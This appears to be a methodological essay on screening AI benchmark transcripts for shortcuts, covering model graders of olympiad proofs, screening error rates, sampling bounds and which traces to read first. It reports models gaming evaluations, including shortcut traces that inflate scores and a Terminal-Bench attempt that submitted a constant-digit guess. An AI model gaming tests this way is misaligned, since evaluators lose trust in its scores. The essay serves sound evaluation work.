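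*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human markers on 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. It measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger differences in marks. Two experts agreed at 0.76. Models given the official solution and marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and without these aids the best model reached 0.53. Some models were also too generous. Kimi K2.5 gave solutions about two marks too many out of seven, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave slightly too few. An evaluator who reads a trace on a research problem will often have no official solution to give the model grader.

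Finding the exact step that fails is harder still. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes Hard2Verify, a test of 200 model-written proofs with a human label on every step. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the best process reward models (models trained to score individual steps) score between 0.35 and 0.60 on it, where 1 would mean judging every step correctly. Most of the graders in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better. But the traces that need grading now also come from stronger models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot.

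### A two-stage review

Using a model to screen traces can save a lot of work even if the model makes mistakes, as long as people check the traces it flags. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 traces, and 500 of them (5%) contain a shortcut. The model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a shortcut | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No shortcut | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
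| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

People then read 925 traces instead of 10,000. Of those, 49% are true cases, and the screen misses another 50. Today's scanners may not be this good. At the scanner test's rates for available answers (75% caught and 20% of clean transcripts flagged), people would read 2,275 traces, only about one in six would be a true case, and the screen would miss 125. The flags are also less useful when shortcuts are rare. If only 50 of the 10,000 traces contained one, the original screen would flag 45 of them along with about 498 clean traces.

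The evaluator knows how many flags were right after reading them, but not how many shortcuts the screen missed. To find out, people can read a random sample of the unflagged traces. If a share p of these contain a shortcut, the chance that 300 of them contain none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. An evaluator who reads 300 and finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged traces contain a shortcut. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of traces read.

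If at most 1% of the unflagged traces contain shortcuts, the screen missed at most about 90. People confirmed 450 of the shortcuts it flagged, so it caught at least 83% of the total. In the example, the true share of unflagged traces with shortcuts is 0.55%, so a sample of 300 would contain none only about one time in five. If the readers found one, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The limit also has to allow for what readers miss. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* assumes that people notice 80% of faults. Readers would then have to find no faults in 3/(0.05 × 0.8) = 75 transcripts to rule out a fault rate above 5%. A scanner that notices only half the faults would need 120 transcripts. For the sample of 300, assuming that readers catch 80% of shortcuts would raise the limit from 1% to 1.25%.

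Measuring a scanner's detection rate precisely takes far more reading. According to the same study, it takes about 100 confirmed faults, which means screening 1,000 transcripts by hand if one in ten has a fault. The study instead aimed for a sample of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, with the results weighted. If people read 25 of 100 flagged transcripts and 25 of 1,000 unflagged ones, each flagged transcript they read stands for four and each unflagged one for forty. This saves a lot of reading, but one missed fault among the unflagged transcripts counts as forty, so a single trace can change the estimate sharply.

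### Which traces to read first

Flagged traces are usually quicker to check than unflagged ones, because the scanners in that study pointed to specific messages where a reader could start. If a flag takes 20 minutes to check on average, 925 of them take about 310 hours. Reading a random sample of 300 unflagged traces in full, at five hours each, takes 1,500 hours. A smaller sample would take less time but leave more uncertainty. If readers found no shortcuts in a sample of 60, the upper limit on the rate among unflagged traces would still be about 5%. That leaves room for some 440 missed shortcuts, nearly as many as the screen had found.

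After the sample, the best order for reading traces depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To find faulty questions, an evaluator should start with the strongest model's failures, as the CORE-Bench team did. OpenAI narrowed SWE-Bench Pro from 731 tasks to 286 before its engineers read any. An evaluator who worries that a score is too high should start with surprising passes, such as a correct answer to a problem the model usually fails, or a short trace on a problem that should take a long argument.

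Disagreements between graders are also worth reading early. Ballon and colleagues found 14 faulty problems or answer keys in 100 disagreements, even though a mathematician had reviewed all the problem statements twice. Failed attempts can reveal weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, requires a program that outputs a digit from 0 to 9. A model submitted a script that always returned the same digit. It failed, but anyone reading the transcript could see that a blind guess had a one-in-ten chance of passing.

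Evaluators should keep these traces out of the random sample, because they chose them for being unusual.
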